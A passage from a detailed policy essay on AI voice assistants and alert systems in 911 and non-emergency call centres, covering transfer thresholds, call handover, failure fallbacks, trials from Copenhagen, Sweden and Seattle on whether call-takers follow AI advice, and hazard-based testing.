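The triggers should apply throughout the call. *How AI Voice Assistants Help 911 Centers Triage Non-Emergency Calls*, from the vendor Prepared, describes a demonstration in which a caller reported a fallen power line that was not sparking, then mentioned sparks and people walking towards it. The AI transferred the call at once without finishing its questions. Centres can add to the AI's rules in plain language, such as one for a lost-dog call in which the dog has bitten someone.

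Fixed triggers still depend on the AI understanding what the caller means. A rule triggered by the word "gun" would transfer a builder whose nail gun had been stolen, but miss a woman who says "he's got something in his hand". The AI should use the whole sentence to decide whether a weapon may be present, and assume there is one if it can't tell.

Requests for a person also add to the workload. If one in ten callers on the invented line made one, that alone could mean 100 transfers a day. Dane County warns that these callers may have to wait while emergencies go first. Waiting is reasonable for someone with a question about a permit, but the AI should keep listening for signs of danger in the meantime. In Arlington County, Virginia, callers can opt out of the automated process at several points and join the non-emergency queue, according to Kane.

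### Who should set the cost ratio

Every centre that uses a threshold has chosen how many needless transfers it will accept to catch one emergency, even if nobody has written the number down. The director of Salt Lake's centre told KSL that its AI is "set very sensitive" to emergencies, but the public can't tell from this whether the AI transfers callers at a 10% risk or a 0.1% risk.

Vendors shouldn't choose the ratio. Motorola Solutions describes working with the San Diego sheriff's office to find types of calls that its AI was transferring unnecessarily, and then giving the AI new procedures to handle them. Removing needless transfers helps callers as long as the AI doesn't also start keeping emergency calls. But a vendor that advertises how many calls its AI keeps from dispatchers benefits from a higher threshold, while callers bear most of the harm when it is too high.

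Call-takers should have a say in the transfer threshold, but their feedback can be one-sided. They notice needless transfers because they have to answer them. They learn of a missed emergency only if the caller rings again or someone checks the calls that the AI kept. Waukesha County's dispatchers give feedback that the centre reviews with the developer every week, and they also review the calls that the AI processes. Without those call reviews, the weekly feedback could steadily raise the threshold.

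Callers would not all choose the same ratio. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that different patients and clinicians can have different thresholds. A man who has had a heart attack may want to speak to a person about any twinge in his chest, while his neighbour may prefer not to bother anyone. The right to ask for a person lets the first man apply his own threshold, but the centre still has to protect the neighbour, who won't ask.

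A centre's medical director and analysts can work on the factual part of the decision. They could start with cardiac arrest, using the estimate that a patient's chance of survival falls by 10% for every minute without compressions. Suppose that 0.66% of the callers in the queue are reporting an arrest, as in Copenhagen. In the hour with 80 calls, the 11 minutes of waiting caused by one needless transfer would take away, on average, about 0.7% of one arrest patient's chance of survival. About 140 needless transfers in those conditions would do as much harm as taking away one patient's whole chance, compared with about 1,900 in the hour with 50 calls.

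This calculation covers only cardiac arrest, and most emergencies on a non-emergency line are less deadly. The analysts would have to repeat it for strokes, fires and assaults, where the effect of delay is less certain. They would also have to make a value judgment about how a disabling stroke or a beating compares with a death.

The public body that runs the centre should decide how many needless transfers to accept to avoid one missed emergency, because it answers to callers and controls how many call-takers are available to receive transfers. It could publish that limit as a plain number, such as 200. It should also state whether the risk threshold for a transfer may rise when the centre is busy, and set a maximum. If the centre can't keep the threshold below that maximum on a normal Saturday night, it has too few staff for the service it has promised.

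## Transferring the call to a person

When the AI transfers a call to a person, it must avoid dropping the call or losing the facts it has gathered. Emergency centres already transfer calls to one another, for example when a mobile call reaches the wrong county, so a centre can use the written procedures for those transfers as a starting point. Under the State of Utah's transfer protocol, the centre that answered tells the caller, "Please do not hang up; I am connecting you with", and names the other agency. It then transfers the call without delay and stays on the line until the connection is complete and the two centres have dealt with the location, callback number and nature of the emergency.

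An AI could follow much the same steps:

1. The AI tells the caller that it is getting a person and asks them not to hang up. If someone dangerous may be listening, it doesn't say why.
2. It keeps the caller's line open while it tries to reach a call-taker.
3. It places the call in the queue by urgency. Among calls of equal urgency, the time the caller has already spent with the AI counts as waiting time.
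4. It sends the location, the callback number and the critical facts to the call-taker's screen.
5. It checks that a person has accepted the call and is speaking to the caller.
6. Only then does it leave.

Telling a caller on the non-emergency line to hang up and dial 911 is not a transfer. Some callers won't do it, and those who do must start again with someone who knows nothing about them. Suicide-prevention experts make a similar complaint about chatbots that recommend a crisis line. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins, quoted in Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), argues that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a trained human.

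Callers may also give up while they wait. The 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline in the United States has people wait for a counsellor when lines are busy, and Oconto County's *What Happens When I Call, Text or Chat the Lifeline?* asks them twice not to hang up. An AI can speak to the caller every few seconds so they don't think the line has gone dead. If the call drops anyway, the centre should ring back, because the caller may still need help. One night in March 2024, staff at Telstra, which answers Australia's emergency number, could not transfer 148 calls. In *Our Triple Zero outage*, Telstra's chief executive, Brady (2024), reports that only 21 of those callers said they didn't need an emergency service.

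The usual American standard for measuring answer times could hide long waits for a person. The measured time ends when two-way communication can begin, according to Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards*. If a centre counts the AI's greeting as the start of two-way communication, its records will show the call as answered at once, even if the caller then waits four minutes for a call-taker. For transferred calls, centres should also publish the time from the first ring until a person speaks.

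### Staying on the line or dropping out

An AI can transfer the call and drop out at once, which is known as a blind transfer. Or it can add the call-taker to the existing call and leave afterwards, which NENA, an American emergency-number association, calls a conference transfer.

A blind transfer can fail without anyone noticing. During a breakdown of Britain's 999 service in June 2023, some calls dropped as operators transferred them and others went back into the queue, according to The Independent's *BT slapped with huge fine after ‘catastrophic’ 999 failure*. A caller whose transfer fails hears silence and has to start again. An AI that is still on the line can explain what happened, try another route and record any change in the patient.

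A human call-taker who stays on the line after a transfer can't answer the next call. This matters much less for an AI, because software can handle many calls at once. The main drawback of keeping the AI on the line is that it might talk over the call-taker, or the caller might not know which voice to answer. The AI should therefore stop talking as soon as the call-taker speaks, and the call-taker should be able to remove it with one key. If the AI is translating, it needs to stay until an interpreter joins.

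The AI needs more than a completed connection to establish that a person has answered, because voicemail or another automated menu can pick up the call. It could treat the transfer as complete only once the call-taker has pressed a key to accept the call and both people have spoken. If the caller stays silent because they can't speak freely, the call-taker's confirmation has to be enough.

### What the call-taker needs to know

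A call can lose information even when the transfer works. On the night of the Australian failure, operators connected 346 calls by hand. Telstra could not send the callers' digital locations with them, according to iTnews' *Telstra fined $3m over Triple Zero outage*, so the emergency services had to rely on what callers could tell them. ACMA's *Telstra pays $3 million penalty for Triple Zero outage* (2024), from the Australian communications regulator, reports 473 breaches of the emergency call rules. These match the 346 calls plus 127 that operators couldn't transfer at all, which suggests that the regulator also counted each call sent without its location as a breach.

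An AI that sits between the telephone network and the call-taker could cause the same loss on an ordinary day. The call-taker's screen might show the AI system's number instead of the caller's, or no location. A centre can test for this before launch by transferring calls from mobiles and landlines and checking which number and location appear.

The summary should begin with the three facts in Utah's protocol, followed by whether the patient is awake and breathing normally, any weapon or other danger, whether the caller can speak freely, and what the AI has already told the caller to do. Answers that could change should be timestamped, and unanswered questions should be marked as unknown. The summary should appear on screen because reading even 40 words aloud takes about 16 seconds.

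A wrong summary can be worse than none. Suppose a woman tells the AI that her husband "keeps dropping his fork and he's talking rubbish, he's had a couple of beers". If the summary reads "intoxicated male", the call-taker may ask how much he has drunk and never ask about his face or arms. If the summary quotes her instead, the call-taker has a fair chance of suspecting a stroke.

Studies of handovers between people show that a call-taker's assessment can influence those who respond to the call. Oslo's ambulance crews spent longer at the scene when call-takers had missed a stroke, and police officers in Gillooly's study tended to adopt the priority the call-taker had assigned. Neither study involved software, but a call-taker who reads an AI's summary also receives a conclusion before hearing the caller.

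To limit this effect, the summary should quote the caller on the main problem and leave out any diagnosis the AI has inferred. The call-taker should also ask again about the few facts that would change the response, normally the address and whether the patient is conscious and breathing. This takes a few seconds, whereas making a frightened caller repeat the whole story would lose most of the benefit of using the AI.

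### When nobody is free

Transfers are hardest when every call-taker is busy. The AI can then wait silently, keep asking questions, create an incident for a dispatcher, or tell the caller what to do for the patient.

In an invented example, a man calls the non-emergency number because his wife has collapsed. Within a minute, he has given the AI the address and said that she won't wake and is breathing strangely. No call-taker will be free for another three minutes, but a dispatcher is working at another desk. In the table, a call-taker who receives no summary takes a minute to recognise the cardiac arrest, and compressions begin two and a half minutes after somebody starts giving instructions. Both times are assumptions. The second is close to the delay that Farquharson and colleagues measured in Scotland between callers confirming the patient's condition and compressions starting.

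| What the AI does during the wait | Dispatcher learns of the arrest | First compression |
|---|---|---|
| Waits silently and passes nothing on | 5:00 | 7:30 |
| Keeps questioning and passes on a summary | 4:00 | 6:30 |
| Also creates an incident at once | 1:00 | 6:30 |
| Also gives compression instructions | 1:00 | 3:30 |

More questions help if the AI still lacks an address or the patient may be getting worse. Here the AI already has enough information to act, and asking about her medical history would only use up time.

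Creating the incident gets the ambulance moving three minutes sooner, at the risk of sending one needlessly. Human call-takers already accept that risk. *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* reports a median of 88 seconds to send an ambulance and 113 seconds to recognise the cardiac arrest. A dispatcher can cancel the ambulance if a call-taker later learns that the woman had only fainted.

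However, in a centre where the same people take calls and dispatch, a new incident may appear on a screen that nobody is watching. The AI would need another way to get attention, such as sounding an alarm at the supervisor's desk, ringing a neighbouring centre or interrupting a call-taker who is dealing with a minor call. The centre could also let the AI send an ambulance by itself in a few defined situations, such as when a patient is unconscious and not breathing normally.

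Giving instructions saves the most time in the table, but the figure of 3:30 assumes that the AI coaches callers as well as Scottish call-takers do, and no deployment has tested this. That time is also faster than in the Swedish study, where callers who followed human call-takers' instructions began compressions a median of four minutes into the call. The AI would still help if it took twice as long as the Scottish call-takers, because the husband would start at about six minutes, half a minute earlier than if he had waited. In practice, the call-taker could take over the coaching at four minutes.

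The AI may tell a caller to press on the chest of a person whose heart is beating. Needless compressions hurt and can break ribs, but a patient who is awake will usually protest, and the caller can then stop. That harm is small compared with the harm that delay does to a patient in cardiac arrest.

The number of people who would get needless compressions depends on what the AI requires before it starts instructions. If 77% of patients were in arrest when the caller was unsure about their breathing, as in the Western Australian recordings, about three people would get needless compressions for every ten who needed them. The number would probably be higher on an ordinary line, because those recordings were all of suspected arrests. If the AI instead gave instructions after every alert, and its alerts were wrong as often as those in Copenhagen, the number would be about 46 for every ten. The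 AI should therefore ask about consciousness and breathing first, then start instructions if the patient is unconscious and the caller can't say that the breathing is normal.

The wording should come from a fixed script that the centre's medical director has approved. For most adults, the script should ask for compressions only, since adding rescue breaths takes 1.4 minutes longer, according to the review *Telephone-assisted CPR*. Children and people who have drowned may need breaths, so the script needs separate instructions for them. When a call-taker joins, the AI should keep counting aloud until they take over the count. Otherwise the husband may stop compressions to explain what has happened.

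The AI should judge the risk of each other instruction separately. Pressing a towel on a wound is unlikely to do harm, even if the AI has misunderstood the injury. But telling a caller to drag someone from a wrecked car or give them medicine could harm a patient who would have been safe until the crew came. Unless there is a more immediate danger, such as fire, the AI should leave those decisions to a person.

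### A lawsuit over a crisis line

A caller who reaches a person may still be in danger if they later go silent. According to WPXI's *Lawsuit accuses 988 Lifeline, care providers of systemic failures* (2026), a woman has filed a lawsuit in Pennsylvania against 988, the non-profit Vibrant Emotional Health, the hospital group UPMC and Resolve Crisis Center over her husband's suicide. She alleges that he contacted 988 on 30 December 2024, met an automated system instead of a trained counsellor, gave answers showing that he was in danger, and then reached a counsellor. She alleges that when he stopped responding, nobody tried to contact him again or arranged a welfare check, and he was dead by the next day.

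Nicol (2026), in *Allegheny County, PA, Firefighter Found Dead*, identifies the man as a firefighter and calls the automated system an AI chatbot. Nicol reports that the family alleges the chatbot asked about his pain level and a survey after he disclosed his intention. WPXI mentions only an "automated system" and doesn't say whether he telephoned, texted or used the website's chat.

The sequence resembles the 988 text service. People who text 988 answer a survey before they reach a counsellor, according to the 988 Lifeline, and its guide *What to expect 988* describes a waiting message with optional questions. Resolve belongs to UPMC, whose *When Hope Is Hard to Come By* describes one of its clinicians answering a student who had contacted 988 from his phone. These sources don't establish which channel the firefighter used. A fixed survey doesn't require AI, so "chatbot" may refer to simple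 scripted software. State Representative Byrnes had earlier used the same word for the text line's automated responses after testing them, according to the Missouri House of Representatives.

The suit's claims remain allegations. WPXI's report contains no reply from the defendants, and 988's general description of its service is not an answer to the suit.

If the allegations are accurate, replacing the automated questions with a person would have solved only part of the problem, because the lack of follow-up came after the counsellor had joined. The AI should abandon its remaining questions and start the transfer as soon as an answer suggests that the caller may be suicidal. If the caller goes quiet, before or after the transfer, a named member of the emergency centre's staff should be responsible for trying to reach them and deciding whether to send someone. That person may need the crisis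 line's help, and NENA's *Standard for 9-1-1/988 Interactions* (2025) recommends how the two services should work together.

### When the AI fails

The AI may also break down during a call, possibly in mid-sentence. The failures in Britain and Australia did not involve AI, but they show how a backup can fail just when a service needs it.

In Britain, BT tried to switch to its backup system about an hour after the trouble began. The instructions were poorly documented and the team didn't know the process, and the partial failure became a total one in which nobody could get through for about an hour. When the backup finally started, it struggled with the number of calls. The disruption lasted 10.5 hours and affected about 14,000 calls, according to the communications regulator Ofcom's *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call service outage* (2023). Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million.

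In Australia, the fault began when many medical alert devices registered on the network at the same time as other activity. A database reached its connection limit, which triggered a software bug that nobody had noticed. Operators turned to a list of 24 backup phone numbers, but eight were wrong. They then emailed callers' details so that the emergency services could ring back, but somebody entered one of the email addresses incorrectly, and finding the mistake took 13 minutes. Brady apologised to the family of a man who had a cardiac arrest and died, but did not say whether the delay contributed to his death.

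A centre can't foresee every cause of failure, so its fallback should work whatever the cause. The telephone switch, which routes calls, should take the call back if the AI doesn't answer within a few seconds or goes silent during a conversation. It can then play a short recording stored on the switch and put the caller in the queue for a person. The recording could offer a key that leads directly to the 911 queue, but callers who press nothing must keep their place. The AI's notes should go to the centre's own system as the call proceeds, so the call-taker still has the address if the AI stops working.

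A check that the software is running will miss some failures, such as when the speech recogniser stops working properly but the voice still greets callers. Automated test calls every few minutes, using a recorded emergency that should trigger a transfer, would catch more of these faults.

The queue also needs capacity for the extra calls. On the invented non-emergency line with 1,000 calls a day, the cautious AI transferred about 22%. If it failed, staff would receive more than four times as many calls from that line, perhaps during the same storm that had cut the AI's data connection. The centre needs a plan for bringing in help. It should also rehearse the whole fallback before launch and regularly afterwards, by ringing every backup number, having each shift make the switch itself, and counting how many test callers reach a person.

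## When the AI and the call-taker disagree

An AI that only listens while a call-taker runs the call never has to transfer the call, but it may disagree with the call-taker. For example, it may flag a cardiac arrest when the call-taker thinks the patient has fainted, and the centre then has to decide which judgement to act on.

Most centres leave the decision to the call-taker, so the AI's usefulness depends on whether call-takers accept its correct alerts and reject its wrong ones.

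### Alerts that changed little in Copenhagen

From September 2018 to December 2019, Blomberg and colleagues tested an AI on calls to Copenhagen's ambulance service. The AI listened to each call and updated the probability of cardiac arrest every second, based on everything said so far. Whenever the probability passed a set threshold, software randomly either showed the call-taker an alert or recorded the alert without showing it.

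The alert appeared prominently on the call-taker's main screen. Call-takers, who were all nurses or paramedics, could ignore it. If they accepted it, they were to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Call-taker recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
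| Call-taker began giving CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

The difference in recognition could easily be due to chance (P = 0.15). Showing call-takers the alerts also made little difference to their speed. They recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one.

This is surprising because the AI had a sensitivity of 85.0% across all calls, compared with 77.5% for the call-takers. Part of the explanation is that the trial included only arrests that the AI had recognised, and call-takers recognised 90.5% of these without help. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5. A rough calculation from the results puts the effect of the alerts between a slight harm and a gain of about seven points, so they may have had a modest benefit that the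 trial was too small to detect.

Call-takers missed 22 arrests despite a visible alert. At the rate they missed arrests when the alert was hidden, they would have missed about 30. The alerts may therefore have helped them recognise about eight arrests, or roughly one in four of those they would otherwise have missed.

Blomberg and colleagues calculated that following every alert would have found 54 more arrests. But the trial had hidden the alert in 32 of those 54 calls, so the call-takers had not rejected good advice in them. (The 54 come only from calls in the trial's main analysis, which is why the number is lower than the 83 estimated earlier from all the arrests.)

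Following every alert would also have meant acting on 4,283 false ones, about 82% of all alerts. In nearly two-thirds of those calls, the call-taker had already sent the full cardiac arrest response. The other 1,519 would have raised the number of urgent ambulance dispatches by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. That is about three more dispatches a day across the city, or 28 for each additional arrest found.

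### A Swedish trial in which staff followed the AI

Randomised trials of AI in dispatch are still rare, and Lee and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the field needs more testing in real conditions before routine use. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at two Swedish centres from 2021 to 2024. It concerned a different decision: which of several waiting low-priority patients should get the next free ambulance.

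Nurses took the calls and questioned each patient. A dispatcher then selected the waiting patients on a screen and pressed a button. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the software marked the patient with the highest risk score, which it had calculated from the nurses' notes and the answers they had recorded. The dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses and could overrule the software.

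The trial counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs later rated worst on a standard scale, the National Early Warning Score. Ties also counted as correct. The last row of the table is a calculation of what would have happened if staff had always followed the score.

| How the patient was chosen | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| At random | 55.7% |
| By staff without the score | 62.5% |
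| By staff who could see the score | 68.3% |
| By the score alone | 72.2% |

Dispatchers chose the patient with the highest score 80.9% of the time when they could see the scores and 54.0% of the time when the trial hid them, so the software influenced their choices. Some may have repeated a comparison in the hope of seeing a hidden score.

The improvement in correct choices is less certain (P = 0.047). The trial ended with 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500. Spangler and colleagues also estimated some missing vital signs by a method that involves chance, and they note that rerunning it can change whether the result is statistically significant.

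### Why people ignore some advice and follow other advice

The two systems made very different demands on staff. The Swedish dispatchers asked for advice when they already had a decision to make, and following it required no additional ambulance. In Copenhagen, the alert appeared during a conversation and was usually false, and following it meant sending an ambulance and a doctor.

People who hear many false alarms may stop responding to any of them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Copenhagen probably had too few alerts to cause this, since the whole centre saw only about five a day. More likely, call-takers gave each alert little weight. If four out of five alerts are false and a caller has just said that the patient is breathing, trusting the caller seems reasonable.

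Doing nothing is still a mistake, because a nearly one in five chance of cardiac arrest easily justifies another question about breathing. An alert could therefore prompt a check instead of displaying a conclusion. For example, it could prompt the call-taker to have the caller count the patient's breaths aloud, which takes a few seconds and sends no ambulance needlessly. Neither trial tested this kind of alert.

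Other AI systems could produce far more false alarms. The stroke model that Iversen and colleagues developed in Bergen had a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 79.6%. Bergen's centre handles about 56,000 emergency calls a year, so the model could raise about 30 false alerts a day if it ran on every call. The researchers had not yet tuned the model's threshold. Raising it would reduce false alerts, but the model would miss more strokes.

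Telling people how confident the AI is may not help them decide when to trust it. The Swedish software marked its choice in red when its confidence was high and in orange when it was low. Its choice was right in 78.5% of the red cases and 67.4% of the orange ones, but staff followed it almost equally often, in 81.7% of red cases and 80.3% of orange ones.

Automation bias, the opposite problem to ignoring good advice, is the tendency to accept a computer's judgement without enough scrutiny. In the Swedish results, the score picked the wrong patient in about 28 of every 100 cases. Staff overruled it in about 19, which reduced the number of correct choices from 72 to 68. At most seven or eight of those 19 decisions can therefore have corrected a mistake, so staff left at least 20 of the 28 mistakes uncorrected.

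Automation bias may not explain all 20, since staff also often chose the wrong patient without the score. But the result shows that people who can overrule an AI may still not notice when it is wrong.

Automation bias can also make call-takers miss a problem that the computer hasn't flagged, because those who rely on alerts may treat the lack of one as reassurance. In Copenhagen, the AI processed only 75% of calls because its servers were too small, so there was often no alert because it wasn't running. The screen should show when the AI is off.

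Trust could also change with experience. Spangler and colleagues found no clear change over time in how often staff followed the score. They estimated that the odds of staff following it fell by 2% a month, which would roughly halve the odds in three years, but the uncertainty range included no change.

Call-takers can learn which alerts to trust only if they find out what happened to the patients, and many never do. *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, an interview study, found that the lack of feedback made it hard for call-takers to judge their own assessments. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have given call-takers more training on the alerts. A centre could also tell each call-taker what the crew found after every alert they dismissed, including the many they were right to dismiss.

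### Seattle, where the AI suggests doing less

The Danish and Swedish systems looked for patients who needed help sooner. Seattle's fire department uses AI to find callers who may not need an ambulance right away.

Since 2022, the department's call-takers (it calls them dispatchers) have been able to transfer people with minor problems to a nurse line in Texas. American Medical Response, the city's ambulance contractor, runs the line. Its nurses can give people advice, arrange a video consultation, order a car to take them to a clinic or send an ambulance.

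The AI comes from the Danish company Corti. Beekman (2026) reports in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, a Seattle Times investigation, that the department first used the AI to check finished calls. The department began using live prompts in December 2023. The AI now listens to every medical call, and when it rates one as suitable for the nurse line, a message appears on the call-taker's screen.

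Accepting a mistaken nurse-line prompt can leave a seriously ill person waiting, which is more dangerous than sending an unneeded ambulance after a false cardiac arrest alert, as in Copenhagen. The nurse can still send an ambulance, but the city's usual limits on arrival times don't apply to it. The city also doesn't record how long these callers wait. The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, acknowledged this to the city council in September, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026).

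The prompts seem to have influenced call-takers. In 2024, a Corti news release credited its technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. The fire department later told Beekman the true figure was 32%. Corti said the increase was in line with the department's protocols.

There was no comparison group, so the prompts may not have caused the whole increase. The increase also doesn't show whether patients fared better or worse. The additional callers may have been people with minor problems who would previously have received ambulances they didn't need, or some may have been seriously ill. To find out, the department would need to know how many prompts its call-takers accepted and how many of those callers later needed urgent care.

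In May 2026, Seattle's fire department had no figures to share on whether the AI was improving outcomes. By September, officials could say only that the University of Washington was evaluating it, according to Beekman in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. The department's medical director, Michael Sayre, co-authored the Copenhagen trial, which lists the university's emergency medicine department among its affiliations. The evaluation will be more convincing if the evaluators had no part in setting up the prompts.

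Sayre had also hoped the prompts would make call-takers use the nurse line more consistently, one of their main purposes, but he said in a 2025 presentation that they had not. Whether a caller gets an ambulance may therefore still depend on who answers. The prompts may have failed at this because some call-takers accept most of them while others ignore them, which would preserve or even widen the differences between call-takers.

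Sayre still described the system as validated and said the next step was to use it for more serious calls. The published results don't support that step, because they show that more callers went to the nurse line but not whether those were the right callers to send there.

In the 2019 memo, one of the city's technology officers warned of bias and recommended ways to reduce the risk, including a plan to share details with the public. The recommendations apparently led to almost no action, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). Some experts now want the department to suspend the AI until a public evaluation is complete, EMS1 reported in November.

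Scoggins told the council that the AI responds to callers' words, pace and tone. An accent or a speech disability could therefore affect its prompts. If the AI misses a danger sign because of a caller's accent, it may wrongly suggest the nurse line. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a separate pilot in which ambulance crews use Corti's software to take notes and correct the transcript before a language model processes it. A call-taker has little time for such a check during an emergency call.

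The department says its approach is conservative, that the call-taker has "ultimate authority", and that nobody is penalised for ignoring a prompt. Corti says its role is to support call-takers, "not replace or override clinical judgment". These protections are worthwhile, especially the lack of penalties. But the Swedish staff were also free to overrule their software, and they left most of its mistakes uncorrected. Seattle's assurances would be more convincing if the department published how often its call-takers reject prompts and how often they are right to do so.

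The AI cannot have caused one death that some accounts also blame on it, because the caller first rang 911 in 2022 and the AI's prompts began in December 2023. Pamela Hogan, aged 71, was sent to the nurse line. According to a lawsuit that her estate brought against the city and American Medical Response, she waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, called back several times, and died without receiving care. The company settled the case in summer 2026. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026) describes the AI as contributing to a wrongful-death lawsuit. Hogan's case still shows what can happen to a caller who is wrongly sent to the nurse line, whether a person or an AI makes the mistake.

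### Who should have the final say

A centre can settle disagreements by one of four rules. Under the first, the call-taker always decides, as in Seattle. Under the second, the AI always decides. Under the third, either can raise the priority, but the AI cannot lower it alone. Under the fourth, someone else decides, such as a supervisor or a doctor.

Two invented calls show how the rules differ. In one, a man says his wife has fainted but is breathing, when in fact she is gasping and her heart has stopped. The call-taker sends an ambulance in normal traffic, and the AI then flags a cardiac arrest. In the other, a student says his flatmate has been drinking and won't wake up properly. The call-taker correctly decides that the flatmate is breathing normally and needs only a routine ambulance, but the AI flags a cardiac arrest here too. The table assumes that a third person needs a minute to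 join the call and reach the right answer.

| Rule | Wife in cardiac arrest | Drunk flatmate |
|---|---|---|
| Call-taker always decides | She gets the cardiac arrest response only if the alert changes the call-taker's mind | He gets a routine ambulance |
| AI always decides | The cardiac arrest response starts at once | He gets a full cardiac arrest response |
| Either may raise, AI may never lower alone | The cardiac arrest response starts at once | A cardiac arrest response sets out, and the call-taker cancels it after checking his breathing again |
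| Third person decides | The cardiac arrest response starts a minute later | He gets a routine ambulance, after a minute of the third person's time |

Leaving every decision to the call-taker makes responsibility clear and avoids most of the AI's false alarms, but it gives the wife little protection. If the Copenhagen estimate is right, an alert changes the outcome in only about a quarter of such calls.

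The wife would do better if the AI always decided, but other patients would do worse. Copenhagen's AI missed about 166 of 1,110 cardiac arrests. Under this rule, a call-taker who recognised one of those arrests could not send the right response.

The results from Bergen's stroke model are a further reason not to let an AI lower a call's priority. Iversen and colleagues looked separately at calls that staff had judged wrongly. The model recognised 9 of 14 strokes that staff had missed, which suggests it could be useful for raising priorities. But it ruled out a stroke in only 9 of 41 false alarms (22%), and across the full dataset it ruled out 19% of real strokes. If it did equally badly on the strokes that staff had recognised, letting it lower priorities would lower the priority of real strokes almost as often as that of false alarms. These groups are very small, and the model may do better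 on the strokes that staff recognise, so the comparison is only a warning.

For cardiac arrest, the best rule is to let either the AI or the call-taker raise the priority. A false alarm wastes all or part of an ambulance trip, while a missed arrest can lead to a death. Copenhagen's figures suggest that its ambulance service could handle the resulting increase of about three urgent dispatches a day.

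The rule works only if the call-taker can't cancel the AI's decision too easily. If one click is enough, a call-taker who is sure that the wife has fainted will cancel the response, and will again be deciding alone. The centre should therefore require the call-taker to have the patient's breathing checked again before cancelling. If the student reports that his flatmate is taking slow, regular breaths and has just pushed him away, the call-taker can cancel. If the husband hesitates or describes long gaps between his wife's breaths, the response should continue.

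Raising the call's priority doesn't start chest compressions either. In the Copenhagen trial, call-takers recognised more than 90% of the cardiac arrests but began CPR instructions in fewer than two-thirds of them. If the caller can't confirm that an unconscious patient is breathing normally, the rule should also require the call-taker to begin CPR instructions.

A centre should decide for each condition whether an AI may raise a call's priority, based on how many false alarms it causes for that condition. If Bergen automatically sent urgent ambulances on 30 false stroke alerts a day, it could run short of crews. Alerts from a model that raises this many false alarms should only prompt the call-taker to ask about the patient's face, arms and speech.

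Raising one patient's priority can also delay another's ambulance. This is unavoidable in the situation Spangler and colleagues studied, where one patient gets the free ambulance and the others keep waiting, so a rule that the AI may never lower a priority doesn't really protect those who wait. The score's choices were better than the staff's, and following it only when its confidence was high would have worked almost as well as always following it (71.8% against 72.2%). If larger trials confirm this, a centre could reasonably follow the score by default when ranking low-priority patients. A dispatcher would still need to overrule it for reasons the score may not reflect, such as a patient lying outdoors in the cold. The trial excluded cases where such facts affected the choice.

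Asking a third person makes most sense when the decision can wait a few minutes. It is a poor choice for a suspected cardiac arrest unless the ambulance is already on its way. Someone also has to be free to help, and the interview study of stroke calls found that heavy workloads and strict time targets made it hard for call-takers to seek advice. The higher priority should therefore stand until the third person has decided.

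In Seattle, the nurse could serve as that third person. But by the time a caller reaches the nurse, the city no longer has to send an ambulance promptly. The nurse would be a better safeguard if ambulances ordered through the nurse line had to meet a time limit, as in some other cities. Bob Kettle, who chairs the council's public safety committee, wants the city to track these waits and consider setting limits. The contractor would have to agree to any limits, because its current five-year contract exempts these ambulances.

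The department could also have call-takers record their own decision before the AI shows a prompt, so that supervisors could tell how often the AI changed it. The AI could then stay silent when the call-taker chose to send an ambulance, and raise an alert only when the call-taker was about to transfer a caller who had mentioned a danger sign.

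## Testing on recorded and simulated calls

A centre can find many of an AI's failures before launch by testing it on recorded or simulated calls, where a mistake hurts nobody. A hazard analysis helps testers choose these tests more systematically, by starting from the harms the centre wants to prevent and working back to the failures that could cause them. Testers who instead try whatever comes to mind will probably start with chest pain, which an AI is unlikely to miss.

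### From a possible harm to a test

One established method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a caller's death, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then map who controls what on the emergency line, including the AI, the call-taker, the dispatcher and the telephone switch. Finally, they list unsafe actions, such as failing to transfer a call or transferring it too late, and work out how each could happen. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), every resulting requirement should trace back to a hazard and a loss, so a supervisor can see why each test exists.

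The method also covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI may operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard. In New Orleans, for example, the software would be following its rule if an injured woman confirmed the crash and hung up.

Suppose a man rings the non-emergency line at one in the morning about shouting and banging in the flat upstairs. The AI records a noise complaint and tells him an officer will look into it when one is free. In fact, the man upstairs is beating his wife. The possible loss is her death or serious injury, the hazard is that nobody able to send help knows about the violence, and the unsafe action is keeping the call instead of transferring it. The table lists five ways this could happen and a test for each.

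| What goes wrong | Test | The AI passes if |
|---|---|---|
| The speech recogniser drops "for help" from "she's screaming for help" | Play the sentence in many voices, with banging in the background | It keeps the words, or treats the audio as unclear and transfers the call |
| The caller has heard screams but doesn't mention them | An actor reveals the screams only if the AI asks whether anyone may be hurt | It asks, then transfers the call |
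| The caller mentions the screams after two minutes of complaining about music | Put the danger sign late in the script | It transfers the call at once, without finishing its questions |
| The transfer reaches voicemail | Make the call-taker's line fail | It stays with the caller, tries another route and alerts staff |
| The AI marks the report as urgent, but nobody opens it until morning | File an urgent report during a night shift | It raises an alarm that a person answers within minutes |

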